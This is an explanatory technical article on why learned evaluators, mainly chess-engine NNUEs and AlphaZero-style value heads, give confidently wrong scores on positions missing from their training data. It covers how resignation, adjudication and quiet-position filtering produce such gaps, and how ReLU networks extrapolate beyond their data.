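# How gaps in training data make learned evaluators confidently wrong

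## Learned evaluators and gaps in their training data

A learned evaluator is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a game position, a state or a piece of text and returns a score. Engineers don't write the scoring rule by hand. They collect examples that already have scores, called labels, and adjust the function until its outputs are close to those labels. Chess programs use learned evaluators to judge positions, and AI companies use learned evaluators called reward models to score language models' answers. The function returns a number for any input in the right format, however little the input resembles the training examples. A coverage gap is a type of input that can occur in use but is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. The score for such an input can be badly wrong, and nothing about it distinguishes it from any other score.

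In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) argue for varied training data by imagining a chess engine trained only on equal positions. They write that such an engine "would throw away 2 rooks for no reason" and still treat the game as level. This is a thought experiment. They did not build the engine, and their own program plays xiangqi (Chinese chess), where they say material matters less than in Western chess. The example is still plausible because of how game programs use their evaluators and what training does and does not measure.

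### Search, material and scores

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes the standard workaround. The program searches ahead through possible moves and stops at some point, an evaluator scores the positions reached, and the program uses those scores to choose a move.

In the simplest version, search assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Write f(s) for the evaluator's score of position s, from the point of view of the side to move, and V_d(s) for the value of s after looking d half-moves ahead. Then

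V_0(s) = f(s), and V_d(s) = the largest value of −V_(d−1)(s′) over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Real programs skip most branches and search others more deeply, but they still depend on f. If f returns 0 for a position two rooks down, the search gives a line that loses both rooks the same value as a sound line that keeps the game level, and the program may play either. The search will expose the mistake only if it reaches something the program can recognise, such as checkmate. It also requires the evaluator to score many strange positions. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18, a version of the leading open-source chess engine, can search more than 500 million positions a second, almost none of which will ever appear on the board.

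Material is the total value of a side's pieces, and a material imbalance is a difference between the two sides' totals. By convention, a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Similar values can be estimated from game results. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used 10,000 fast games that the program AlphaZero had played against itself to fit a formula that predicts the result from piece counts alone. With the pawn set at 1, they obtained 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen. Engines traditionally give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so a deficit of two rooks should lower a side's score by about 1,000.

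Pawns make an uneven ruler. As LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out, a player one pawn behind can often hold the game and a player two pawns behind mostly cannot, while the step from ten to eleven changes nothing. Many programs therefore work with the probability of winning. Stockfish now scales its displayed score so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of a win, using games between equally strong copies of itself. (Whether such a probability can be trusted on unfamiliar positions is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.)

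Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64% against the weaker player. Tan and Watkinson Medina's learned evaluator won 65% of its games against the handwritten one it replaced, a gain they estimate at about 100 Elo. Because that figure is an average over whole games, it would barely change if the evaluator failed on some type of position that those games seldom reached.

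### NNUE and value heads

Most strong chess engines now use an NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. Yu Nasu designed the first one in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In the version Klein describes, the input is a list of about 82,000 yes-or-no facts, such as "own king on e1, own pawn on a2". An ordinary move changes only a few of them, so the program updates its earlier calculation instead of starting again. The rest of the network is small and outputs a score in centipawns. This design makes it fast enough for a search that visits millions of positions a second. Stockfish gained more than 80 Elo when it added an NNUE in August 2020 as an alternative to a formula that experts had written and tuned.

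AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, took the other approach. It has one large network with two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates the game's result as a number v between −1 and 1, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The network took much longer to evaluate a position, so AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the day, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It made up for this by searching more selectively, concentrating on the moves that the network rated highly.

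For coverage gaps, the labels matter more than the speed. A value head learns from game results. AlphaZero plays a game against itself and labels every position taken from it with the final result. An NNUE usually learns from another evaluator's scores. The first Stockfish networks learned from millions of positions that an engine had scored after a moderately deep search. The networks in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In both cases, a person or program chooses the positions, and the evaluator learns only from those.

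### Why a missing type of position leaves no trace in the loss

The training distribution, P, is the set of probabilities with which different inputs appear in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the standard training objective as an average over it:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with the pair (x, y) drawn from P.

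Here x is an input, y its label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong score, known as the loss. For AlphaZero's value head the penalty is the squared error (z − v)², where z is the actual result of the game. Chess has a finite number of positions, so the average is a sum with one term for each of them:

R_P(f) = Σ P(x) · (average penalty for f at x).

Let G be a set of positions to which P gives probability zero, for instance all positions where one side is two rooks behind. Every term from G is multiplied by zero, so two evaluators f and g that agree everywhere outside G have equal losses, however much their scores differ inside G.

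In the two-rooks case, every training position is level, so every label is close to 0. An evaluator that counts material correctly fits these data very well. An evaluator that returns 0 for every position fits them just as well, but it gives away rooks. Even an evaluator that awards 1,000 centipawns to the side that is two rooks behind could have an equally low training loss.

Engineers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest, and testing on the part they held out. This check cannot distinguish f from g. The held-out positions also come from P, so none of them lies in G, and f and g get the same score. D'Amour and colleagues note that a good score does support a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude that, without further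 assumptions, engineers cannot use such a test to decide which of several models to trust on out-of-distribution inputs, those that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. To decide that, they need test inputs from another source, like the seven sets of chess boards with zero training probability in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

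In practice, different models often fit the same training data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. The resulting models performed about equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe particular behaviour. This suggests that the training data had not pushed every model towards the same mistake, because then they should all have failed in the same way.

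*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when enough training data will make a learner accurate and when it may not, for yes-or-no labels without errors. If the true rule is one of finitely many candidates and every input has some positive probability of appearing in training, a large enough sample brings the error as low as one likes, with as high a probability as one likes. Without the condition on the inputs, this guarantee can fail. For any class of at least three candidate rules, the paper constructs a training distribution that covers infinitely many inputs but leaves out distinctions on which the test depends. For every learning method and sample size, some true rule in the class then leaves the learner with more than a fixed amount of error at least half the time. This worst-case construction is not evidence about any particular chess network, but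 it rules out the general claim that more data must eventually help.

The zero-probability argument shows only that the data doesn't force the right score inside G, not that the score will be wrong. Different functions can fit the training data equally well, and the network's design, the fitting procedure, and any extra terms in the objective determine which one training produces. AlphaZero's objective, for example, includes a penalty on large weights, which breaks ties for reasons unrelated to chess. Sometimes the resulting function is still right inside the gap. A formula that adds up piece values, and has learned a rook's value from positions where one side is a single rook ahead, will score a two-rook lead about right. Experiments are needed to find out what real networks do in a gap.

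### Four causes of a wrong score

If an engine really does score a position as level when one side is two rooks down, missing data would explain the error, but so would three other faults, and we can't identify the cause from the score alone. The same problem affects nearly all the evidence on chess engines, Go programs and reward models, because much of it begins with a wrong score that somebody came across.

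If the type of position was absent from the training data, collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) calls the resulting uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", meaning that only data from a different source can remove it.

A rare type of position looks much like a missing one from the outside, but mistakes on it do affect the loss slightly. A value head's squared error is at most 4, so a type that makes up one in a million positions adds at most 0.000004 to the average loss. A tiny improvement on common positions can outweigh that. More data from the same source can help with a rare type, however. Stockfish 18's developers could train on over 100 billion positions, which would include about 100,000 examples of a one-in-a-million type.

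Wrong labels can mislead an evaluator even when its training data has no gaps. An NNUE trained on another engine's scores also learns that engine's misjudgements, and a larger dataset only makes it learn them more thoroughly. Tan and Watkinson Medina describe a related problem with positions in the middle of a tactical exchange, where an imminent capture or check will soon make the score out of date. They warn that an engine trained on such positions may sacrifice pieces at random and fail to count material correctly. This is nearly the same as the two-rooks symptom, but it can occur even when the data include many lopsided positions. Their remedy is to discard every position whose immediate score differs from the result of a search by more than 60 or 70 centipawns, depending on the type of search.

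Finally, the network may be too small, or its inputs too crude, to represent the right answer. Stockfish used to send positions with a large material difference to a second, smaller network, which was quicker to run. A developer removed it in May 2026. The commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), suggests that the small network's poorer evaluation was weakening the engine. It also cites a game with a fortress, a defensive set-up that extra material cannot break, which the engine seemed to misjudge because the material difference sent every position to the small network. One would expect a coverage gap to show in positions with very unequal material, but the developer's explanation concerns the network. The message reports no check of the small network's training data, so it does not rule out a gap.

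The four causes can also work together. A small network will tend to use its limited capacity on common positions, which makes rarity more harmful. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), which draws similar lines between limited data, limited models and a change of domain, warns that its sources of error are not strictly separable in practice. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to repair one fault, retrain, and see what improves. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) reports such a test. The researchers either cleaned up noisy labels or added the missing examples, retrained the model, and looked for test points where a wrong prediction became correct. The equivalent for a chess evaluator is to add or remove one type of position while keeping the labelling method and the network the same.

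## How whole types of position go missing from training data

Developers exclude positions in which one side is two rooks behind without meaning to, through a series of choices that each improve the engine or save time. To build a dataset for a game evaluator, they choose starting positions, have people or programs play from them, decide when to stop each game, pick positions from the record and give each one a score. Every step before the scoring makes some types of position rarer.

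The range of positions in Tan and Watkinson Medina's xiangqi data starts to narrow with the choice of games. They collected 44,000 tournament games that masters played between 2008 and 2024, then had engines play another 30,000 games from random positions in those games. All 74,000 games therefore start either from the normal opening position or from a position that masters had reached.

### Starting positions and strong play

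Strong players rarely lose a lot of material for nothing, and between equal engines a level position tends to stay level. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces a statistical model that Stockfish's developers fitted to 109 million positions from about two million games the engine played against itself. When the score is 0.0 and the two sides together still have 58 of the 78 points of material they started with, the model gives a draw rate of more than 98%. The developers expect that rate to approach 100% as engines improve. Material can become unequal during a drawn game, but the side with less usually has enough in return to hold the draw. So if every game starts level, stronger players will produce fewer examples of a side that is behind in material with nothing in return.

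About half of the 109 million positions come from games that one side won. Since level positions almost always lead to draws, most of those games were probably uneven early on.

An engine that always plays its best move from the normal starting position would keep repeating much the same game against a copy of itself, so developers vary the start. One method is an opening book, a file of positions reached after a few ordinary moves. *SF wiki exploration*, a Lichess forum post, quotes the Stockfish project's notes on training data, which describe a generator that plays games against itself and records positions with their scores. The notes also mention a book called noob_3moves. The example command for Stockfish's trainer uses the same book in matches that pick the best newly trained network, so those matches are likely to miss many of the unusual positions that the training games miss.

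Another method is to begin each game with random moves. Connor McMonigle, who wrote the engine Seer, described the usual procedure in a 2021 reply to Apostol's *NNUE training set generation*. The program makes about four half-moves at random and then plays against itself, searching to a fixed depth. Some engine authors use more random moves. When Marshall asked for advice in *Generating original training data* (2025), Tim Jones recommended seven or eight, and Zevra's author reported using 10 to 12 and saving only the positions after them.

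Random opening moves can lose material. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses test positions made by playing ten random moves for each side. In one example, White can capture a knight, and Stockfish puts White more than three pawns ahead. McMonigle thought that the usual recipe represents both balanced and imbalanced positions well, so a modern chess dataset may well contain some imbalance. But random opening moves lose pieces while the board is still nearly full. To reach an endgame in which one side is two rooks behind, the game has to continue long after the outcome is clear.

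AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, varied its games by choosing each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had tried each option. It also added noise so that the search might try any legal move. The search could still reject bad moves, so this probably added variety among reasonable moves more than it added outright blunders.

Apostol had asked whether a program could play random moves for the whole game, which would be much faster. McMonigle had not tried it, but recalled that a developer of the engine Koivisto had done so with poor results. He thought a dataset should not contain too many extremely lopsided positions, because a chess program abandons a line as soon as it finds that one of the players has something better elsewhere. If a position is hopeless, the program abandons the line whether the evaluator returns −1,000 or −1,500. This is a good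 reason not to use much of the data to measure exactly how lost a position is, but it assumes that the evaluator already returns a very low score there. If the evaluator returns 0, the program may not abandon the line, so the data need enough lost positions to teach the network that they are lost.

McMonigle himself seems to have tried building training data backwards from endgames, which does not depend on strong play from the opening. Christopher Whittington recalled in *Games for Training NNUE?* that McMonigle first trained a network on six-piece endgames, for which tables give the exact result. He then used that network to help score seven-piece positions, and repeated the process with more pieces. Such a dataset can include positions that no good player would ever reach.

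### Resignation and adjudication

An evaluator would learn about large deficits mostly from positions that come after a game is decided, but many games end at that point. Human players resign, and programs that generate training games also resign to avoid wasting computing time on thousands of decided games.

AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimate of its chances fell below a threshold. The program set the threshold automatically, so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it gave up. To measure that share, it switched resignation off in 10% of its games and played them to the end. It played 25,000 games in each round of training, about 2,500 of them with resignation off. The network learned from positions drawn evenly from the latest 500,000 games, which included about 50,000 with resignation off.

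AlphaGo Zero played about a tenth of its self-play games without resignation to check the resignation threshold, and those games also supplied training examples. Positions beyond the point of resignation could enter the data only through those games, so they were about a tenth as common as they would have been if no game had allowed resignation. If every game had allowed it, the data would have contained no such positions.

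The 5% limit applies to all resignations taken together, so it gives little protection against errors in rare types of position. If one such type accounted for 1% of resignations, AlphaGo Zero could have resigned wrongly every time it met that type and still stayed within the limit.

In adjudication, the program running the games awards the result before the game ends. Jones advised Marshall to declare a win once the score has been huge for several moves. Adjudication affects the labels as well as the choice of positions. Suppose an engine wrongly scores a fortress as an easy win. The program stops the game and records a win, so a network that learns from game results receives a label that confirms the mistake. If the game had continued, it would have ended in a draw, and the label would have been correct.

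Some developers also generate complete games. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, whose engine Stoofvlees won the world computer chess championships of 2023 and 2024, has published its training data. *Stoofvlees Training Data* includes about 4 GB of games played to completion "without early adjudication/resignation", stored separately from about 229 GB of other training data. The complete games are therefore less than 2% of the total by file size. Pascutto also notes that long endgames and drawn games are under-represented. As with AlphaGo Zero, a small share of complete games can prevent a total gap, but late, decided positions remain far rarer than they would be if every game ran to the end.

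### Filtering for quiet positions

Developers usually keep only quiet positions from the remaining games, meaning those in which no capture, check or other immediate threat is about to change the material balance much. Suppose White has just left a rook where Black can capture it without losing anything in return. Material is still level, but a search will score the position at about −500 for White. A small network would have to calculate the capture to reproduce that score. It doesn't need to do this in play, because chess programs run a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position has settled and only then uses the evaluator's score. Filtering therefore focuses training on the kind of position the network will have to score.

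Tan and Watkinson Medina give an explicit algorithm. It goes through every position in the games, tries every legal move, and tests the position P that results. Let E(P) be the immediate score from an existing evaluator, Q(P) the score after a quiescence search, and N(P) the score after an ordinary search that considers all moves. The algorithm keeps P only if the side to move is not in check and

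|E(P) − Q(P)| ≤ 60 and |E(P) − N(P)| ≤ 70,

with all scores in centipawns. The Q test removes a position in which a player can take a rook for free on the next move. The N test removes a position in which a knight can attack the king and a rook at once and win the rook a move later. Tan and Watkinson Medina chose the two margins by testing, and warn that unfiltered data made training slower and sometimes stopped it from converging. They report no match between networks trained with and without the filter, so their results do not show how much strength it adds.

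Stockfish's developers compared training on all positions with training on a filtered set. Tomasz Sobczyk, who worked on the trainer, described the result in a 2022 reply to nkg114mc in *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?* He recalled that training on all positions made the networks around 100 Elo weaker. In nkg114mc's own experiments with a simpler, linear evaluator, the loss was 60 to 80 Elo. These differences are large for top engines and explain why nearly everyone filters. In *Best practices for NNUE training data generation?*, an engine author passes on the same basic rule, which is to avoid checks and positions where the best move is a capture.

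Stockfish's trainer used that rule as a fast approximation. It skipped a position if the recorded best move was a capture or the king was in check, which removed between 20% and 40% of the data, depending on the source. nkg114mc found about 23% in each of three datasets. *NNUE — Newbie Questions* calls the option "--smart-fen-skipping" (FEN is the standard notation for chess positions).

The filter affects coverage because it removes the position right after a blunder. If Black leaves the queen hanging on move 20, White's best move is to take it, so the trainer skips that position. After the capture, the position is quiet and Black is a queen down with nothing in return, so the network could learn from it what a queen is worth. But a human player would probably resign at once, and an engine might play on for only a few moves before adjudication ends the game. The dataset therefore keeps 20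 moves of roughly level chess and at most a few positions in which Black is a queen down.

Developers can also follow the captures to the end and keep the quiet position found there. An older Stockfish trainer did this during training, and Jonathan Kreuzer describes a similar method in *Tactics in training data*. Sobczyk could not test this method properly, because saving the final positions made the files about 15 times larger. It may be as good as skipping for ordinary play, but the two methods treat blunders differently. Skipping discards the position with the hanging queen, while following the captures replaces it with one in which the queen is gone, even if a player resigned before that point.

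Tan and Watkinson Medina's algorithm tries every legal move, which should have a similar effect. Suppose that in a master game one player captures a rook and the other recaptures. The algorithm also tries all the moves that the second player rejected. After most of them, that player is a rook behind, and if nothing else is under threat, the scores E, Q and N will be close together. The position then passes the filter, although no master would have allowed it.

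They also recommend that at least 40% of the data have scores beyond 100 centipawns in either direction, with at least half between −100 and 100. This would rule out a dataset of only level positions. But a dataset with no advantage larger than two pawns could still meet the target, and it would contain no examples of a side two rooks behind.

Filtering out positions because their scores disagree can also remove useful training data. In the thread that Apostol started, a contributor reported that the best recent Stockfish networks had learned partly from a file nicknamed "wrong". The file contained positions whose immediate score did not match the score from a search, the kind that Tan and Watkinson Medina's margins are meant to remove. The two practices can be reconciled, because an evaluator can misjudge a position even when the best move is a quiet one. Skipping captures and checks keeps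 many of these misjudged positions in the training data, while removing every large disagreement discards them along with the tactical ones.

### Selection by compensation

A dataset can contain many positions in which one side has much less material but almost none in which that side is simply losing. This happens if the side with less material nearly always has compensation, which is players' term for something gained in return, such as an attack on the enemy king or a pawn about to become a queen. In xiangqi, according to Tan and Watkinson Medina, a strong attack can make up for several missing pawns.

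A simple model shows why compensation is so common in the games of strong players. Write the value of a position for one side, in pawns, as

V = M + C,

where M is the material difference and C is everything else. Suppose that good play, together with early resignation, keeps V between −t and t. Then every position in the data satisfies

C ≥ −M − t.

If a side is nine points of material behind (M = −9) and t = 2, C must be at least 7, so every position in these data with a queen-sized deficit also has compensation worth at least seven pawns. The data include plenty of positions with M = −9 and plenty with C close to 0, but none with both. A developer who only counted material differences would see queen-sized deficits and conclude that the data cover them.

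Real games are less tidy, because players blunder, adjudication takes a few moves, and the value of an attack does not simply add to the value of the pieces. But the quiet-position filter makes the selection stronger. In unfiltered data, a side that is a queen behind is often just about to recapture, and the filter removes those positions. In the positions that remain, the side that is behind either has real compensation or is plainly lost, and resignation and adjudication remove many of the lost positions. A network trained on this data can give material too little weight. The strength of the selection will vary with the dataset, and random opening moves should weaken it, because they lose pieces without regard to what the player gets in return.

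Developers cannot solve this by removing the positions with compensation, because an evaluator needs examples with and without it to learn the difference between a sacrifice and a loss of material. Tan and Watkinson Medina's old evaluator, which only added up a value for each piece on its square, regularly fell for opening traps in which the opponent gave up four pawns for a mating attack. Some filters remove examples of compensation. At least one engine author discarded positions where the evaluator had put one side about two pawns ahead but the other side went on to win. Many of those results will have been misleading labels because the side that was ahead blundered later, but others will have correctly reflected compensation that the evaluator had missed.

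### How much of a game the records cover

Pleiss and colleagues measured how quickly chess games reach unrecorded positions. They wanted to know which positions a language model might have memorised, but they could not inspect its training text, so they used the Lichess masters database as a substitute. It contains more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by players rated 2,200 or higher. They generated 50 games, choosing each move from Stockfish's top three, and looked up every position. They counted a position as covered if it was in the database or had at most seven pieces, because published tables contain all positions of that size.

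Coverage started high and dropped quickly. It was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board, and began to rise again around move 49. The late rise came entirely from the tables. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each position occurs only once in a table, while an early opening position can occur in thousands of games. An evaluator trained only on games would get no benefit from the tables.

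The measurement shows that even sensible play soon leads to positions found in no master game in the database, but not that an evaluator will misjudge them. Most middlegame positions are new in this strict sense, and engines play them very well because these positions share their material, pawn structure and piece placement with positions in the training data. In their test sets, Pleiss and colleagues likewise treat positions reached by ten random moves per side as close to familiar chess, although none is in the database. To create positions far from familiar chess, they place the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

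A coverage gap concerns a whole type of position, so developers cannot find one by looking up exact positions. They have to decide which types might matter and count the positions of each type. For the two-rooks case, they would count the positions in which one side is about ten points behind, then check how many of those are quiet and give that side no compensation for the missing material.

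## What a network outputs where it has no training data

When the training data don't determine an evaluator's score for a position, the score depends on the evaluator's initial weights, its design, and what it learned from other positions. A formula with two weights is enough to show much of what can go wrong.

### A score with two weights

Let m be the material difference and k the strength of the attack, both in pawns and both from the point of view of the side to move. The evaluator's score is

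s = a·m + b·k,

and the true value is m + k, so a perfect evaluator has a = b = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, goes through the examples and changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the squared error (s − y)², where y is the label. With a step size η, the changes are

a ← a − 2η(s − y)·m and b ← b − 2η(s − y)·k.

Suppose that material is level in every training position, so m is always 0. Training then never changes a, while b moves to 1 as it should. The finished evaluator fits the training data perfectly whatever value a started at, but that value determines how it scores a position two rooks down with no attack (m = −10, k = 0). The score is 0, or exactly level, if a started at 0. It is −2 if a started at 0.2, and +2 if a started at −0.2, as if losing two rooks were an advantage.

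A penalty on large weights, like the one in AlphaZero's objective, breaks this tie in favor of the wrong value. The errors don't affect *a*, so the penalty shrinks it at every step until it is close to 0, wherever it started. Without the penalty, *a* would keep its starting value, and a developer who started it at 1 would get the right score without any lopsided examples.

In the second case, which strong play tends to produce, deficits nearly always come with compensation. If the compensation is exact, k = −m and every label is 0, so the squared error becomes (a − b)²m². Training can make a and b equal, but the data don't determine whether both should be 1, 0.3 or 0. Each step lowers one weight by as much as it raises the other, so their sum stays fixed and both end at the average of their starting values. If both start at 0, the error is already zero and the weights don't change. The evaluator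 then scores a lost queen with no attack (m = −9, k = 0) as 0, no matter how many positions in its data have a queen missing.

Real compensation is never exact. Write k = −m + e, where e is a small surplus or shortfall that averages zero and is unrelated to m. The average loss is now

(a − b)²·E[m²] + (b − 1)²·E[e²],

which reaches zero only at a = b = 1, so the data do contain the answer. The trouble is speed. If deficits are typically about five pawns and the compensation is typically off by about one, gradient descent makes the two weights equal about 100 times faster than it brings their common value to 1. For much of the training run, the evaluator looks accurate on positions with large deficits while it still badly undervalues material.

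Other data can also fill the gap. Adding positions with level material and attacks of different strengths fixes b at 1. The compensated positions require a = b, so a must also be 1, and the evaluator correctly scores the lost queen at −9 without having trained on one. But this works only because the formula is a plain sum. Suppose the evaluator had a third term, c·m·(m + k). This term is zero whenever m = 0 or k = −m, which includes every training position, so c keeps its starting value. For the lost queen with no attack, the term equals 81c, so a starting value of 0.1 would cancel almost the whole deficit. Neural networks can represent a huge number of such terms, so the data can leave the output for some combinations of inputs undetermined even when they cover each input well.

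### The same gap inside an NNUE

An NNUE has a column of weights for each of its yes-or-no inputs. When an input is on, the network adds the input's column to a set of running totals, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. Training changes a column only on examples where its input is on.

The simplest encoding in Lombardo's thesis, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (2024), has 768 inputs, one for each combination of 64 squares, six types of piece and two colours. Sixteen of them can never be on, because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece. Training never changes the weights of these "dead features", but this is harmless because no legal position uses them. An input that is off throughout training but comes on in play does cause a problem, because the network then adds a column of untrained weights, usually random numbers, to its totals.

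Larger encodings create more chances for this. Another input set that Lombardo describes has a separate copy of the 768 inputs for each square the player's own king can occupy, 49,152 in all. Strong players seldom move the king to the middle of the board while most pieces are still on it, so many of the inputs for those king squares are probably active very rarely.

Stockfish's developers reduce this problem by letting related inputs share weights during training. The trainer's source file *feature block* calls the extra shared inputs "virtual" because they exist only in training. One might stand for "rook on a5" wherever the king is. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Features*, the ordinary weights start at their usual initial values, the virtual weights start at zero, and the trainer merges the two when it exports the network. If no training position has a rook on a5 with the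 king on e5, the merged weights for that input are a reasonable but noisy first guess, made up of the ordinary weights' random initial values plus whatever the network learned about rooks on a5 with the king elsewhere.

A two-rook deficit is a different problem because it switches off two familiar inputs without switching on any unusual ones. When both sides have the same number of rooks, an evaluator that gives +5 for each of its own rooks and −5 for each enemy rook returns the same scores as one that gives 0 for both. The network can still learn different values for rooks on different squares, so it can learn that a rook is better on an open file without learning what a rook is worth.

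The same argument applies to the whole network. Let d_i be the ordinary value of the piece behind input i, positive for the player's own pieces and negative for the opponent's, so that the d_i of all active inputs add up to m. Adding r·d_i to the weight from each input i to a hidden unit changes the unit's total by r·m. This is zero in every level position, so the final score there stays the same whatever the later layers do. Training on level positions with plain gradient descent never corrects this part of the weights, because its gradient is also proportional to m. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can change it, but not in response to any error about material. Sharing weights between king squares doesn't help, because the shared weights can be changed in the same way without affecting the score in level positions.

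In the 2021 forum thread *None-GPL NNUE probing code*, Daniel Shawul described an NNUE that had learned more advanced features but failed to learn piece values. Another contributor suspected the training data, since people tend to use games between very strong players. Shawul accepted this explanation for networks trained on existing data with labels from deep searches, but said that an NNUE that learned from scratch by playing itself had the same trouble, even though it had no shortage of bad positions. Shawul thought the design might make piece values hard to learn without shared weights or a direct input for material. Missing positions may therefore explain the failure with existing data, while the network's design may explain the failure with self-play. Neither report includes measurements.

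Most NNUEs also limit the output of each hidden unit. After adding up the columns, the network replaces every total below 0 with 0 and every total above 1 with 1. Tan and Watkinson Medina's xiangqi network does this to 256 totals, takes a weighted sum of the results, and squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. In any position, the weighted sum cannot be larger than the absolute values of its 256 weights and constant term added together, so an NNUE of this kind cannot produce an arbitrarily large score. But once losing two rooks has pushed the relevant units to their limits, losing a third barely changes the score.

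### A curve learned on half its range

Klein's second example, which doesn't involve chess, is a network trained to learn y = x² from 10,000 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 50. The network has two hidden layers of eight units, and each unit uses the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As a test, Klein left the numbers 2 and 4 out of the training data. The network returned about 3.2 for 2 and 23 for 4, where the right answers are 4 and 16. These errors are small on a curve that rises to 2,500, and a plot of the network's output from 0 to 50 looks like the true curve. The network failed between 50 and 100, where it had no training data.

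Both results follow from the shape of a ReLU network's output, which for a single input is a chain of straight pieces. Training puts the joints where they help the chain follow the curve. Between two joints a distance h apart, a straight piece that meets x² at both ends is off by at most h²/4. If Klein's network used eight equal pieces, the largest error inside the training range would be about 10, roughly the same as the error at x = 4.

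The final piece continues in a straight line past the last joint. The tangent to x² at 50 is 2,500 + 100(x − 50), which falls short of the true curve by (x − 50)². At 60 it gives 3,500 instead of 3,600, which would be good enough for many purposes, but at 100 it gives 7,500 instead of 10,000. A trained network's last piece would probably be a little flatter, since it has to fit a stretch of the curve below 50. If that stretch began at 40, the network would return about 7,000 at 100.

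More data from the same range would do little to change this, because points inside the range don't show where to put a joint outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² with ReLU networks of 12 hidden units, which can have at most 12 joints. As they went from 5 to 150 training points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of joints in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the joints better.

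### Straight lines beyond the data

Klein's network has one input and an evaluator has thousands, but a similar pattern appears with more inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what a ReLU network returns along a straight path leading away from the origin, the point where every input is zero. Let v be the direction of the path and t the distance along it. They proved for networks with two layers that, as t grows,

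f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v·h,

where β_v is a constant slope for that direction. The gap between the network's actual slope and β_v shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and very small training steps, an idealisation that researchers call the neural tangent kernel regime.

A ReLU network's output is made up of a finite number of linear pieces, so along any direction it eventually becomes a straight line. Xu and colleagues tested how soon this happens. They trained ordinary networks of different sizes on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 outputs along each one starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line.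 In most directions, then, the output becomes nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data.

A straight continuation is correct if the true function is also straight in that direction. Material is a sum of piece values, so it is a linear function, but a network may still extrapolate it wrongly if its training data leaves out some directions. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, including far outside its data, if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. When the researchers left some directions out, the networks often failed, even though the true function was linear.

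One of their tests closely resembles the case of the evaluator that has only seen level positions. They fixed the first input at 0.1 in every training example, let the others vary, and then tested the network on inputs where the first one varied too. The errors were often large. In other tests, they trained networks on only positive values for some inputs, and the networks often did badly on negative ones. This suggests that examples of being ahead may not be enough to teach an evaluator about being behind. The result fits Tan and Watkinson Medina's recommendation that half the positions in a dataset favour the side to move and half favour the opponent.

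Xu and colleagues relate their condition to misleading correlations in data. Their example is a photo collection that includes places without sand but shows camels only in deserts. Training data in which queen deficits always come with an attack has the same kind of gap. Xu and colleagues also point out that a linear formula needs less varied data than a network does, because a network has many more ways to fit the same examples. The extra term c·m·(m + k) in the two-weight example is one of those ways.

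The straight line comes from the ReLU function, and other designs extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks built from the S-shaped tanh function extrapolate tanh well if the training range is wide enough, but not other functions. When the units squared their inputs, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic well but four-layer networks did not, because each added layer raises the degree of the polynomial. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes a theorem about polynomial networks, which multiply features together. Outside the training data, their output along a given direction is a polynomial, and the network's design limits its degree. Such a network could continue Klein's curve correctly, but it could also be wrong by far more than a straight line would be.

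A network's design can be a poor guide to its behaviour, however. Rocha and colleagues found that the error of a GELU network grew without limit on both sides of its data. A GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU, is nearly straight for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones, which might suggest that the network would grow on one side and flatten on the other. The error probably grew on both sides because a trained network contains some units that grow in one direction and some that grow in the other.

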